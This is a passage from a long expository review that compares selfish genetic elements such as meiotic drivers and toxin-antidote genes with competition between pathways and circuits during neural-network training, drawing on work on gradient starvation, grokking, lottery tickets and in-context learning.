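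Suppressor genes counteract particular drivers. A driver harms genes elsewhere in the genome and usually gives them no benefit, so a mutation that blocks the driver can spread. Selection for suppressors is especially strong when a driver on a sex chromosome skews the sex ratio, because members of the rarer sex have more offspring on average. Several known suppressors began as damaged copies of the driver and make small RNA molecules that match its sequence and silence it. But surveys have found no clear suppressor of the t haplotype, despite its age, and Presgraves and colleagues don't know why suppressors evolve against some drivers and not others.

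### Drivers that leave no visible trace

A suppressed driver is hard to detect because its carriers reproduce normally. A driver that the whole population carries is also hard to detect, because no other variant remains for it to displace. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* suggests that drivers that don't harm their carriers mostly go unnoticed because they would spread to the whole population very quickly. The known cases are therefore probably not typical.

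The fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* has a well-documented hidden driver, an X-chromosome gene called *Dox*. When active, *Dox* stops sperm with a Y chromosome from maturing, so males that carry it father mostly daughters. A suppressor gene called *Nmy*, on another chromosome, normally silences *Dox* and keeps the sex ratio even. Researchers discovered the system only when they crossed *D. simulans* with a related species and some of the hybrid males fathered far more daughters than sons.

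*A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. I* (Tao, Masly and colleagues, 2007) showed that the broken suppressor came from the *D. simulans* laboratory stock, where its frequency was about 6%, and not from the other species, as had seemed obvious. Males with two broken copies fathered up to 93% daughters at 18 °C but only about 60% at 25 °C. A test run only at 25 °C could therefore make an active driver look like a slight imbalance in the sex ratio.

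A normal sex ratio doesn't show that the driver is absent, either. In the companion paper, *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. II* (2007), Tao, Araripe and colleagues found that males with neither a working driver nor a working suppressor also had a normal sex ratio among their offspring. We therefore can't distinguish those males from males that have both by counting sons and daughters.

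*Dox* belongs to a family of similar genes. *Essential and recurrent roles for hairpin RNAs* (Vedanayagam, Herbette and colleagues, 2023) tested two suppressors of that family, *Nmy* and *Tmy*, by deleting them from otherwise normal flies. Males without *Nmy* fathered about 90% daughters at 18 °C. Males without *Tmy* were completely sterile at all three temperatures tested. However, males without *Tmy* were fertile if their X chromosome naturally lacked certain *Dox*-family genes. This shows that males needed *Tmy* to silence genes that would otherwise ruin their sperm, although the sterility alone could be mistaken for evidence that *Tmy* is needed to make sperm.

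Transposable elements can be hidden in the same way. P elements swept through wild populations of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* during the twentieth century, after geneticists had isolated many of their laboratory strains. When wild males with P elements mate with females from those old strains, the elements become active in the offspring and cause sterility, mutations and broken chromosomes. The reverse cross produces fertile offspring. *Har-P, a short P-element variant, weaponizes P-transposase to severely impair Drosophila development* stresses that the daughters of the two crosses have the same genetic make-up. Their outcomes differ because a mother with P elements puts small RNAs into her eggs that silence the elements, while a laboratory mother has none to pass on.

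Parts that gain at the organism's expense can go undetected even in heavily studied species. *A Cryptic Cytoplasmic Male Sterility Unveils a Possible Gynodioecious Past* describes a hidden pollen-blocking system in *Arabidopsis thaliana*, the standard laboratory plant. *Divergent C. elegans toxin alleles are suppressed by distinct mechanisms* reports that most strains of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, including the standard laboratory one, carry a working toxin gene but have lost its antidote. Small RNAs appear to keep the gene silent.

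### How an ordinary gene becomes a toxin

The evolution of poison-antidote systems is hard to explain, because a toxin that appeared without an antidote would kill its carriers, and an antidote would have no use before the toxin existed. *Recurrent evolution of selfishness from an essential tRNA synthetase in Caenorhabditis tropicalis* (Tikanova, Ross and colleagues, 2025) reports three such systems in another worm and traces all three toxins to copies of a single gene, *fars-3*, which encodes part of an enzyme that every cell needs to build proteins.

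In these systems, the mother puts toxin into all her eggs, and only embryos that inherit the linked antidote gene can remove it. If each parent has one copy of the toxin-antidote pair, a quarter of the offspring inherit no copy and are poisoned. If they all die, the pair's frequency rises from one-half to two-thirds among the survivors, because the deaths remove copies of its rival without adding copies of the pair.

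All three antidotes belong to a family of proteins that mark other proteins for destruction. Tikanova and colleagues propose that an ancestor of the antidotes happened to bind the normal *fars-3* protein. This did little harm, because the ancestor was active only briefly in the early embryo. When the neighbouring genes for these two proteins were later duplicated together, the spare copy of *fars-3* could accumulate mutations that made its protein toxic, because the antidotes' ancestor was already there to destroy it. Selection then favoured a stronger toxin and a more specific antidote. In *How good genes became selfish* (2025), an interview published by their institute, IMBA, the researchers add that the two genes had to be close together on the chromosome so that offspring would inherit both.

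The evidence for this history is indirect. A single early binding event is the simplest explanation for the genes' family trees and their positions in related species, but nobody has observed the ancestral interaction. Tikanova and colleagues also can't rule out that the extra copies of *fars-3* were useful to the worm at first.

One of the three systems had no visible effect in the offspring of the two wild strains that the researchers crossed, because both strains had enough antidote. The researchers found it when they deleted a group of four antidote-like genes whose function they didn't know. About 57% of the resulting embryos and larvae died, and another 20% developed very slowly or had few offspring. Worms that also lacked the toxin gene were healthy, so the worms had needed the antidote only because they carried the toxin.

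### When the conflict lasts

A hidden driver, one that has been silenced or has become universal, no longer has an advantage, so selection stops preserving it and mutations gradually destroy it unless one happens to restore the bias. For a conflict to persist, the part first needs a way to be passed on that doesn't depend on how well the whole organism does. The t haplotype has one through sperm, mitochondria through seeds, and transposable elements through inserting new copies of themselves. Most cancers can't outlive the body, which is why they recur without improving from one generation to the next. A circuit in a neural network would need a way to stay strong that didn't depend on reducing the loss.

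The harm to the organism must also be too small, or come too late, for selection to remove the part. At least 15% of plant, animal and fungal species have B chromosomes, which are extra chromosomes the organism can do without, and many persist through drive. Harmful parts persist more easily in small populations, because chance outweighs slight differences in fitness there. A part that does severe harm can also persist if few of its carriers are affected. The t haplotype, for example, kills embryos only if they have two copies.

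Finally, policing has to be weak where the part gains its advantage. Biologists have found more than 20 drivers on the sex chromosomes of *Drosophila* and only one on its other chromosomes. This is partly because drivers on the sex chromosomes skew the sex ratio, which is easy to notice. But the X and Y chromosomes also don't recombine with each other, so a driver on one can target the other without risk of a suicide combination.

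## How gradient descent lets one pathway crowd out another

Backpropagation calculates every weight's gradient from one loss for the whole network, so it seems that no part can gain at the whole's expense. The t haplotype can spread in mice even when its carriers do worse, because the share of a mouse's sperm that carry it is separate from the number of offspring the mouse has. A circuit, by contrast, has no fitness of its own apart from the shared loss.

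The mathematics makes this objection stronger. With very small steps on the full training set, the loss L changes at the rate

dL/dt = −Σ (∂L/∂w)²

The sum has one squared term for each weight, and a squared term can't be negative. So no weight ever moves in a way that, by itself, raises the loss. A circuit could grow by damaging the rest of the network only if at least one weight moved that way.

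But many different networks can have the same loss. Which of them training reaches depends on how fast each part grows along the way.

### Two pathways that share one error

Suppose a network's output y is the sum of several pathways, and pathway i multiplies its own input xᵢ by two weights, aᵢ and then bᵢ:

y = Σ aᵢbᵢxᵢ

The error e is the target minus the output, and the loss is half the error squared. Gradient descent in very small steps then changes the weights at the rates

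daᵢ/dt = bᵢxᵢe and dbᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢe

Call the product aᵢbᵢ the pathway's strength, sᵢ. By the product rule, it changes at the rate (aᵢ² + bᵢ²)xᵢe. Two weights that start out equal stay equal, so each square is just sᵢ, and

dsᵢ/dt = 2xᵢsᵢe

Each pathway grows in proportion to its current strength, as a population does. All the pathways share the same error, e, so a pathway that removes this error stops the others from growing.

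Suppose two pathways both start at a strength of 0.001, with inputs of 2 and 1 and a target of 1. The first pathway's percentage growth rate is always twice the second's, so when the second has grown r-fold, the first has grown r²-fold. Their combined output, 0.002r² + 0.001r, reaches the target when r is about 22. At that point the first pathway has a strength of 0.489 and supplies about 98% of the output. The second supplies the other 2%, although on its own it would have grown until it supplied all of the output.

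If the first input changes sign after training, from 2 to −2, while the correct answer remains 1, the network's output becomes about −0.96. A network that relied only on the second pathway would still output 1, and one that relied equally on both would output 0. All three networks have a training loss of zero, as does any other network whose two pathways' contributions sum to 1 in training.

### What decides the winner

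Both inputs predict the target perfectly in training, and the first pathway wins only because its input is a larger number. Changing the set-up changes the split:

| Change to the example | First pathway's share of the output | Output if the first input changes sign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | −0.96 |
| Second input is in smaller units, so it reads 4 instead of 1 | 3% | 0.94 |
| Second pathway starts at 0.032 | 50% | 0.01 |
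| Both pathways start at 0.1 | 80% | −0.60 |
| Second pathway's weights take steps twice as large | 67% | −0.33 |
| Slight weight decay, with training continued until nothing changes | 100% | about −1 |

Changing the units reverses the result, even though it adds no information. The second pathway can also match the first if it starts about 32 times as strong. When both pathways start stronger, they have less left to grow, so the gap between them has less time to widen.

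Weight decay is the only change in the table that makes a pathway shrink. If decay pulls each weight towards zero at a rate λ, the growth rule becomes

dsᵢ/dt = 2sᵢ(xᵢe − λ)

The first pathway stops changing when the error is λ/2. That error is too small to maintain the second pathway, which shrinks to zero. Decay reduced the number of circles in the clock problem in a similar way.

Depth also changes how much a pathway gains from a head start. If two pathways have equal inputs and two weights each, and one starts twice as strong, it stays twice as strong and ends with two-thirds of the output. With three weights each, the same head start gives it about 97% of the output.

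Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this kind of growth for networks whose layers only multiply and add. They found that when several independent patterns link inputs to outputs, the time to learn each pattern is inversely proportional to the strength of its correlation. Its starting strength in the network matters much less. By their formula, a pattern that starts at a millionth of its final strength takes only twice as long to reach half strength as one that starts at a thousandth.

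In the exact solution, each pattern has its own error, so the network still learns the weak patterns, but later. In the two-pathway example, the slower pathway never catches up, because the faster one has already removed the error that the slower one needed in order to learn.

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studied networks in which pathways do share an error. The networks learned to map an input from one of several sources to the right output on one of several channels. A separate pathway for each source-channel pair would give zero training error, and so would a single pathway shared by all pairs, but only the shared pathway would also work for pairs that never appeared in training.

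The shared pathway tends to dominate because its weights receive gradient from every pair that uses them, so they learn faster. It did so reliably once training covered about 40% of the pairs. In a test on images of handwritten digits with 10,000 pairs, accuracy on the untrained pairs also became nearly perfect at around 40% coverage.

Networks reached zero training error whether their starting weights were large or small, but only those with small starting weights could handle pairs they hadn't been trained on. Saxe and Lewallen's team set by hand which connections were active for each input, so their results don't show that an ordinary network would find the same pathways. Still, crowding out was an advantage here, because the pathway that learned fastest also generalised best.

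### When an easy feature starves the others

Ordinary classifiers have a related problem called gradient starvation, in which a network that has learned one feature barely learns others that would also help. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the network becomes more confident in the right answer. Once an easy feature has made the network confident in the right answer for an example, that example adds almost nothing to the gradient, even if it contains other useful features.

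*Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens when two features differ in strength and the training examples link them. The proof covers only two-way classification by extremely wide networks, whose output is nearly a linear function of their weights, but the paper also tests more realistic networks.

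In one experiment, a network had to sort handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). The researchers coloured the digits so that colour usually matched the label in training but matched it only 10% of the time in the test. An ordinary network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% in the test, far worse than guessing. Another network, trained with a penalty on large outputs that limits how confident it can become, scored 70.0% in training and 68.4% in the test. It had learned both colour and shape, and it usually relied on shape when the two conflicted.

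An experiment on photographs of celebrities gave a similar result. The task was to tell blond hair from dark, and blond men were only 0.85% of the training images. An ordinary network was right 94.6% of the time on average but only about 40% of the time on its worst group. Training with a version of the penalty raised the worst group's accuracy to 83% and lowered the average to 91.6%, so anyone comparing the two networks by average accuracy would have chosen the ordinary one.

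These experiments are weaker evidence about pathways than about features. They show that a network neglected information it could have used, but they don't identify the circuits involved. The penalised digit network also had much lower training accuracy, so the two networks didn't perform the training task equally well. The researchers tuned the digit experiment using the test conditions, which developers usually can't do. The paper presents the digit result as a probe of which features a network learns.

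Weight decay doesn't necessarily prevent gradient starvation. In a small two-dimensional example, the network kept ignoring one of two useful features despite weight decay, dropout, longer training and a different optimizer. But starvation can be useful when the dominant feature remains reliable, because it may stop a network from fitting accidental details of the training data.

### How noise removes pathways

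Most training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which adds noise. This noise can eliminate a pathway even when the average gradient would make it grow. Suppose a pathway grows by 60% on one batch and shrinks by 50% on the next. The average change is 5% growth, but after both steps the pathway is 20% smaller. The losses compound because each change is proportional to the pathway's current strength.

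A pathway whose two weights both reach zero can't recover, because both gradients in the growth equations are then zero whatever the error. Two neurons can also get stuck as duplicates. If their incoming and outgoing weights are identical, they get identical gradients, so they stay identical and together compute only what one neuron could.

*Stochastic Collapse* (2023) finds that gradient noise can pull a network into such traps, depending on how large the noise is relative to the curvature of the loss around the trap. Enough noise can draw a network to a point where a small change in its weights would lower the training loss. The paper reports evidence of collapse in trained deep networks, where some neurons had vanished or become redundant.

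This is an exception to the rule that no weight moves in a way that raises the loss. Each step lowers the loss on its own batch, but a series of steps can take the network away from a lower average loss. The exception gives little support to the strong claim, because noise removes pathways here without giving any of them a way to prevent its own removal. In a simplified linear model, the collapse improved performance on new data.

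### Whether this is selection

The strongest reason to call this competition selection is that the pathways' shares follow an equation from population biology. If p is the first pathway's share of the total strength, the growth rule gives

dp/dt = 2e · p(1 − p)(x₁ − x₂)

The share of one asexual type changes this way when it competes with another, with 2ex₁ and 2ex₂ as their growth rates. The factor p(1 − p) is the same variance that appeared in the cooperator example.

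However, a pathway with a strength of 0.4 is one pathway with larger weights, not 400 copies of a pathway with a strength of 0.001. The equation therefore describes only the sorting that the weak claim needs.

Another comparison treats the whole network as the organism. A parent network has two offspring, each with tiny random changes to its weights, and the fitter one is more likely to become the next parent. Harmful changes are then less likely to survive than helpful ones, so the average step points in the direction that raises fitness fastest. The argument requires a fixed measure of fitness, continuous weights, mutations equally likely in every direction, and no mixing of genes between parents.

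Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, extends this idea to populations. Selection multiplies the number of individuals with each genotype by their fitness, and mutation then spreads the genotypes out slightly. For a tight cluster of genotypes with average φ, fitness F and variance σ², a shorter derivation in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* gives

φ′ = φ + σ²∇log F(φ) + ξ

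where φ′ is the average in the next generation. This is a gradient step with added noise ξ, and the variance acts as the step size.

Mutation adds variance to the population every generation, which would eventually make the approximation fail. The simulation keeps the variance small by following a random subgroup, and the noise comes from the chance difference between the subgroup's average and the whole cluster's. For the simulation to be faithful, this noise has to match the variance removed. Ordinary batch noise does not necessarily match it, so Grimmer adds the required noise to standard training methods. Adam, a widely used optimizer, also needs a change to how it carries momentum over from earlier steps.

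Both derivations support the shared-loss objection. In both, a genotype corresponds to all of a network's weights, and offspring inherit it whole, apart from mutations. No weight can reach the next generation without the others, so selfish genes like the t haplotype cannot arise. Even if gradient descent is a form of natural selection in this sense, it selects among whole networks.

Some critics think evolution is the wrong comparison for training. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that an animal takes billions of learning steps in its lifetime, but what it learned is lost when it dies. Evolution then only slightly changes the balance of traits in the next generation. Training keeps the results of earlier steps in the weights, so it is more like learning within one lifetime.

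Another alternative is to compare training to selective breeding, since developers choose the training data and the loss much as a breeder chooses an animal's surroundings and the traits to breed for. But a breeder must wait for useful variants and then accept or reject whole animals, while gradient descent adjusts every weight according to that weight's effect on the loss.

Unlike choosing hens by their own egg counts, gradient descent accounts for the harm that one pathway does to the network's present output, because the gradient measures the effect on the whole loss. But it doesn't account for the growth that the second pathway misses once the first has removed the error. That missed growth doesn't increase the loss until the first input changes sign.

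## Competition between circuits observed in training

The two pathways that shared an error were a theoretical example. To look for similar competition in real networks, researchers identify a circuit, track its strength during training, and compare that strength with the network's scores on training and test examples.

### Winning tickets

The idea that some parts of a network win and others lose became popular through experiments with pruning, which means removing weights from a trained network. Pruning can remove more than 90% of the weights without loss of accuracy, but the small network that remains usually learns badly if it starts again from new random weights. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found a way round this:

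1. Give a network random weights and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the smallest weights.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their values in the copy, and train again.

Frankle and Carbin repeatedly trained a network, removed about a fifth of the remaining weights, and reset the rest to their starting values. They called the subnetworks they found this way winning tickets. In a network of 266,000 weights that reads handwritten digits, the 21% of weights left after several rounds reached their best validation loss 38% sooner than the full network did. Even 3.6% of the weights could match the full network. The starting values mattered as well as the connections. When the 21% subnetwork was given new random weights, it took 2.5 times as long to reach its best loss and was half a percentage point less accurate. Both versions eventually got every training example right, so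 final training accuracy didn't reveal the difference.

Frankle and Carbin also suggested that ordinary training finds and strengthens a well-initialised subnetwork, which would make training a form of selection among circuits already present. They labelled this an "untested conjecture", and their experiments can't confirm it. A winning ticket still has to learn the task, so it doesn't start as a working circuit. The experiments also train it in isolation, so they don't show what the same weights do when the rest of the network is present.

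The bigger problem is that nobody knows which weights to keep until the full network has finished training, so the choice carries information about the finished solution back to the start of training. Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, found that a ticket starts in a region of possible weights from which training leads back to the pruned solution it came from. After training, it computes nearly the same function as that solution. They concluded that tickets succeed by relearning that solution.

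The original method of resetting the weights to their values at step 0 also fails on larger networks. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, Evci and colleagues had to reset them to their values at step 5,000 of training. The resulting ticket, with a fifth of the weights, scored 75.75%, compared with 76.75% for the full network. Gradient descent had already changed the weights by step 5,000, so whatever made the ticket good may not have been there at the start. The clock-arithmetic networks also suggest that useful structure can form during training, since they re-formed circles that the researchers had erased before training.

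### Grokking as a change of circuit

Better evidence of competition comes from grokking. A network that groks memorises its training examples early on but does badly on new ones. After much more training, it suddenly starts getting the new ones right too.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied competition between circuits in a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. Each input was a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the right answer was the product of three of them. The network had to learn from 1,000 examples which three to use. To find the neurons that determined its predictions, the researchers removed neurons with the smallest incoming weights first, for as long as the rest still gave the same predictions as the whole network. After the jump in accuracy on unseen inputs, only six neurons remained in three runs and eight in the other two.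 Before the jump, far more had remained.

They then measured each neuron's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, throughout training. For most of the memorising phase, those few neurons had about the same average norm as the others. Shortly before the jump, their norm began to grow rapidly while that of the others shrank. Those few neurons alone soon reproduced the network's predictions on the test set, and the remaining neurons became worse at doing so.

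Part of this result follows from the method. The researchers chose the winning neurons for their large weights at the end of training, so the norms of these neurons had to grow at some point relative to the others. The timing of that growth is more informative, as is the finding that so few neurons could come to determine the predictions. Training accuracy was already near 100% and did not reveal this change. The number of neurons determining the predictions can be calculated from training data alone, but it fell at the same time as the test score rose, so it did not predict the rise.

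The earlier, larger subnetwork did more than store examples. In a separate experiment on clock addition, Merrill and colleagues found that a network could already solve some new sums before the jump. Its score matched the share of test sums that appeared in the training data with the numbers swapped, such as 5 + 3 for 3 + 5. It had apparently learned that order doesn't matter in addition. With division, where order does matter, the score before the jump was near zero.

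### Why the late circuit wins

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer a reason for the change of circuit. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to add on a clock with 113 hours. Such a network gives each possible answer a score called a logit, and the prediction loss falls as the right answer's logit pulls ahead of the rest. Larger weights can produce larger logits, but weight decay adds a cost:

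total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (norm of all weights)²

Here α sets the strength of weight decay. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from a small parameter norm. When two circuits both answer every training example correctly, gradient descent can still lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

Varma and colleagues reproduced grokking in a simulation with two circuits, each a fixed table of answers with an adjustable strength. One table, the generalising circuit, was right on new examples, and the other was wrong. Grokking appeared when the generalising circuit was more efficient but slower to learn. If it was less efficient, the test loss stayed high. If both circuits learned at the same speed, the test loss fell from the beginning.

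A short calculation shows how the two circuits divide the work. Let their strengths be g for the generalising circuit and m for the memorising one, and let their norms be P·g^(1/κ) and Q·m^(1/κ). The number κ corresponds roughly to the number of layers, because multiplying every weight in κ layers by c multiplies the output by c^κ. On training examples, both circuits raise the right logit equally, so the prediction loss depends only on g + m. If the circuits use separate weights and κ is below 2, the cheapest division is

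g/m = (Q/P)^(2κ/(2 − κ))

In the simulation, κ was 1.2 and Q was twice P, which gives a ratio of 8, so the memorising circuit keeps a ninth of the total strength. If κ is 2 or more, the memorising circuit has no strength in the optimal arrangement, as happened to the slower of the two-weight pathways under weight decay.

In one training run, the network had perfect training accuracy by step 200. By step 1,500, the generalising circuit was contributing more to the correct logit than the memorising circuit was. The test loss began to fall only at about step 3,500, some 2,000 steps after the balance between the circuits had apparently shifted, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. The exact gap is uncertain because the measure tends to overstate the generalising circuit's contribution. It counts every part of the logits that fits the rotation method, including any part that memorisation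 produced.

### Reversing the jump

The efficiency account also predicted that grokking could run backwards. A memorising circuit needs more weight for each extra example, whereas a generalising circuit handles new examples without changing. Varma and colleagues confirmed this difference by comparing networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, with networks that relied almost entirely on the rotation method. Memorising should therefore be more efficient below some critical number of training examples.

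To test the prediction, they trained networks on all 12,769 possible sums, then continued training on only a small subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other sums fell almost to zero while accuracy on the subset remained perfect, an effect they called ungrokking. The drop occurred at about the same subset size regardless of the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts, and similar drops occurred in many of nine other tasks.

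Networks usually forget when new training data pushes out what they learned from old data, but this network forgot without any new data. A developer who watched only accuracy on the current training examples would have seen a perfect score while the network lost a method that worked on every sum.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch in that range, and at least six clearly settled at middling test accuracy, apparently with a mixture of circuits. The critical size also depends on a network's training history, because the circuits already built affect which one dominates. Networks that had already generalised kept about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach that level.

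Some networks also grok without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete, and suspect that gradient descent has some other tendency with the same effect as weight decay.

Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, argue that a subnetwork's structure matters more for generalisation than its weight norm. They trained a network on addition modulo 67 until it generalised, removed 60% of its weights, and reset the rest to their starting values. This "grokked ticket" learned the training and test sums at almost the same time. Tickets taken before the original network had grokked didn't fully generalise. Neither full networks with the same starting norm nor equally sparse networks made with other pruning methods were quicker to generalise.

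These controls rule out a small norm or sparsity alone as the cause of the faster jump. They are weaker evidence against the efficiency account, which concerns how large a logit a circuit produces for its norm, rather than the norm alone. A grokked ticket, like other tickets, also starts with information from earlier training, because its connections come from a network that had already found the solution.

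### Predicting which circles survive

In grokking, a generalising circuit replaces one that fails on new examples, but any of the circles competing on the 59-hour clock could help solve the task. Ding and colleagues found that a circle's initial strength and the change in its strength over the first four steps both predicted whether it survived. Weight decay made most circles shrink from the start, and those that shrank least were more likely to survive. How closely the starting numbers resembled a circle had no clear effect on its survival.

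A simple classifier that used both initial strength and early change separated circles that survived from those that did not with 83.8% accuracy. Since only three to five of 29 circles survive, predicting failure for every circle would be right 83% to 90% of the time. Unless the researchers balanced the two groups, the classifier adds little to the correlation they reported for initial strength.

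More circles survived when each number had a longer list of weights to represent it. Ding and colleagues compare the length of the list to the resources in an ecosystem. They also tried to describe the circles with the equations that ecologists use for predators and prey, which multiply the sizes of two populations together. Those equations fitted the measurements but became unstable when the researchers used them to predict a whole run. A simpler equation worked better:

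dx/dt = Ax + b

In this equation, x lists the circles' strengths, and each entry of the table A gives one circle's effect on another's growth. Negative entries indicate competition and positive entries indicate cooperation. Both kinds appeared, and the equation still described training well when most entries were zero.

With 29 circles, A and b contain up to 870 adjustable numbers, so a close fit doesn't prove that one circle caused another to shrink. Changing the starting weights directly gives better evidence. In one set of runs, the researchers left only two circles with substantial strength at the start. The stronger one always survived, but sometimes a circle that started with almost no strength grew back instead of the second.

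### Two strategies that share a layer

The circles compete within one method of addition, but Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, followed a network that changed its whole method while continuing to solve the training task. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a pattern from the current input without changing the weights. It often appears during training, and in some experiments it later disappears.

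The task used images of handwritten characters from 12,800 classes, each with a fixed label. Every training sequence showed two characters with their labels and then a third character, from the same class as one of the first two. The network had to give its label. It could find the matching character in the sequence and copy the label beside it, or it could remember over many sequences which label belonged to which class. Either method gives the right answer, so Singh and colleagues needed special tests to tell them apart:

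| Change to the sequence | What success depends on |
|---|---|
| The two labels become 0 and 1 | Copying from the matching character |
| No character matches, but the right label is present | Remembering the label |
| No character matches, and the right label is absent | Remembering the label without any help from the sequence |
| The two labels change places | Copying scores 100%, remembering scores 0% |

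The network was a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads, which move information from one position in the input to another. It first learned to copy. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, copying and remembering were both present, and the balance gradually shifted toward remembering. By the end, the network gave the remembered label when the two labels changed places. However, it could use its memory only if the right label appeared somewhere in the sequence, and it barely beat chance on the third test. Its final method therefore combined remembering with reading the sequence.

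To locate the change, the researchers combined layers from different moments of training. When they put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, all but the very early ones behaved much as before. When they froze the first layer, the network's behaviour stopped changing. The competition was therefore in the first layer. At first, its heads passed information about each character to the label after it, which let the second layer find the matching pair. Later, each head mostly attended to its own position, and the second layer used the result to pick out the remembered label. In both cases, the second layer copied the chosen label to the output.

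Sharing the second layer helped copying appear. Singh and colleagues trained a network on sequences whose labels kept changing, so only copying could work, and it got stuck for a long time. When they gave it the second layer from a fully trained hybrid network, it learned quickly. In this setting, copying arose more easily when the data also allowed a rival method.

This help depended on timing. The researchers trained another network on data that only the hybrid method could solve and took its second layer at different points in training. Copying could build on that layer only if it was taken between roughly 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. When they moved the whole network to the ordinary data late in its training, copying never appeared. An established method can apparently prevent a new one from developing by leaving little error for it to reduce, much as the faster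 pathway did in the growth equation.

Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". They reduced it to a model with four lists of adjustable numbers, a, b, c and d, whose target values have stars:

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the next, and ‖ ‖² adds up the squares of the results. Copying needs a, b and c, while the hybrid method needs d, b and c. The shared lists b and c represent the second layer. Because the two errors are multiplied together, getting either method right removes most of the loss. The last term penalises having a and d at the same time, which represents competition in the first layer.

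The constant μ keeps copying alone from quite bringing the loss to zero. In the simulation, μ and α were both 0.1. Because d had 160 numbers and a had 20, d was slower to learn, so copying formed first. As d grew, the last term pushed a back to zero and copying disappeared. If μ is zero, the two methods end up equally good, and the one learned faster stays.

The model assumes the competition and the sharing that the experiments had already found, so it isn't separate evidence for them. But it led to a new experiment. Copying requires the network to match two different drawings of the same character, which may make it slightly less accurate than remembering. When the researchers made the two drawings identical, copying no longer faded. The same change also stopped the fading in 12-layer transformers, where copying had been fading more slowly and hadn't disappeared by the end of the ordinary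 run.

### A search that found shared parts instead

Singh's competing methods shared one layer, and Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) found even more sharing when they looked for separate competing circuits in a language model in *The Heuristic Core*. They worked mainly with BERT, which had already been trained on a large body of text, and trained it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT soon did well on ordinary examples. Its success on trick examples, such as a pair of sentences that differ in who did what to whom, came only later, a delay that resembles grokking.

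To test whether separate circuits were competing, the researchers started from 12 different random settings and searched for subnetworks, smaller sets of attention heads and other layers that gave nearly the same answers as the full model. If the circuits were competing, the subnetworks that handled the tricks should have had few parts in common with those that didn't, and the number of parts needed to match the model's performance should have fallen as the model generalised.

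With half of the model's parts removed, the subnetworks scored within 3 percentage points of the full model on ordinary examples, but their accuracy on one kind of trick example ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. With 70% removed, nearly all the subnetworks failed on the trick examples. Nine of the model's 144 attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, whether or not it handled the trick examples, an overlap that would almost never occur by chance. The same nine heads were already present just before the model began to generalise. From then on, the number of parts needed to match the model's performance on the trick examples rose sharply instead of falling.

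Four of the nine heads connected words that occurred in both sentences, a shortcut that often gives the right answer but fails on the trick examples. The model still needed some of these heads, so they were not all remnants of a losing circuit. Removing a single head cut accuracy on sentences with subject and object exchanged from 86.7% to 45.4%, but accuracy on ordinary examples fell only from 83.3% to 82.9%. Removing three heads cut these accuracies to 3.6% and 80.4%, respectively. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model generalised by adding heads that build on the simple ones.

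This is good evidence against separate rivals among BERT's attention heads in this kind of training, but it doesn't exclude competition on a finer scale. The search could only keep or remove whole heads and whole feed-forward layers, and it never removed a feed-forward layer, so it would have missed rival groups of neurons inside those layers. Some heads may also have tracked repeated words before the extra training began, in which case any competition that produced them was already over.

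### From small networks to large ones

The clean takeover seen in grokking probably doesn't carry over to large language models. Varma and colleagues point out that their account needs two groups of circuits, one learned quickly but inefficient and the other learned slowly but efficient, with none in between. A language model needs many circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and other skills, and these are likely to differ widely in learning speed and efficiency. Efficiency is also harder to define when no circuit gets every training example right. Gains and losses among so many circuits could be gradual and might never produce a visible jump.

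In larger networks, researchers have observed internal changes that barely show up in ordinary scores. BERT's accuracy on ordinary examples levelled off long before it had added the attention heads it needed for the trick examples, and Bhaskar and colleagues found similar results in RoBERTa and GPT-2. They warn that models with 7 billion parameters or more might generalise differently. In the 12-layer transformers, copying faded so slowly that training stopped before the outcome was clear. The final weights of a larger model could likewise contain an unfinished competition.

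Training settings may matter as much as size. In earlier experiments by several of the researchers who later studied coopetition, in-context learning faded without weight decay but stayed strong with it. Varma and colleagues, who cite these experiments, suggest that copying is the more efficient circuit when there is enough data. If so, two developers could train the same model on the same data and end up with models that use different methods, because of a setting neither chose for that purpose.

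## Modules, rules and agents that earn their own score

Gradient descent gives a circuit no score apart from the shared loss, so a circuit is unlikely to persist by making the network's output worse. Other learning systems score each part separately, for example by a rule's record of success or an agent's wealth, and use these scores to decide which parts to keep. A part can then persist by raising its own score, whether or not that helps the whole system.

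### A rule that credited itself

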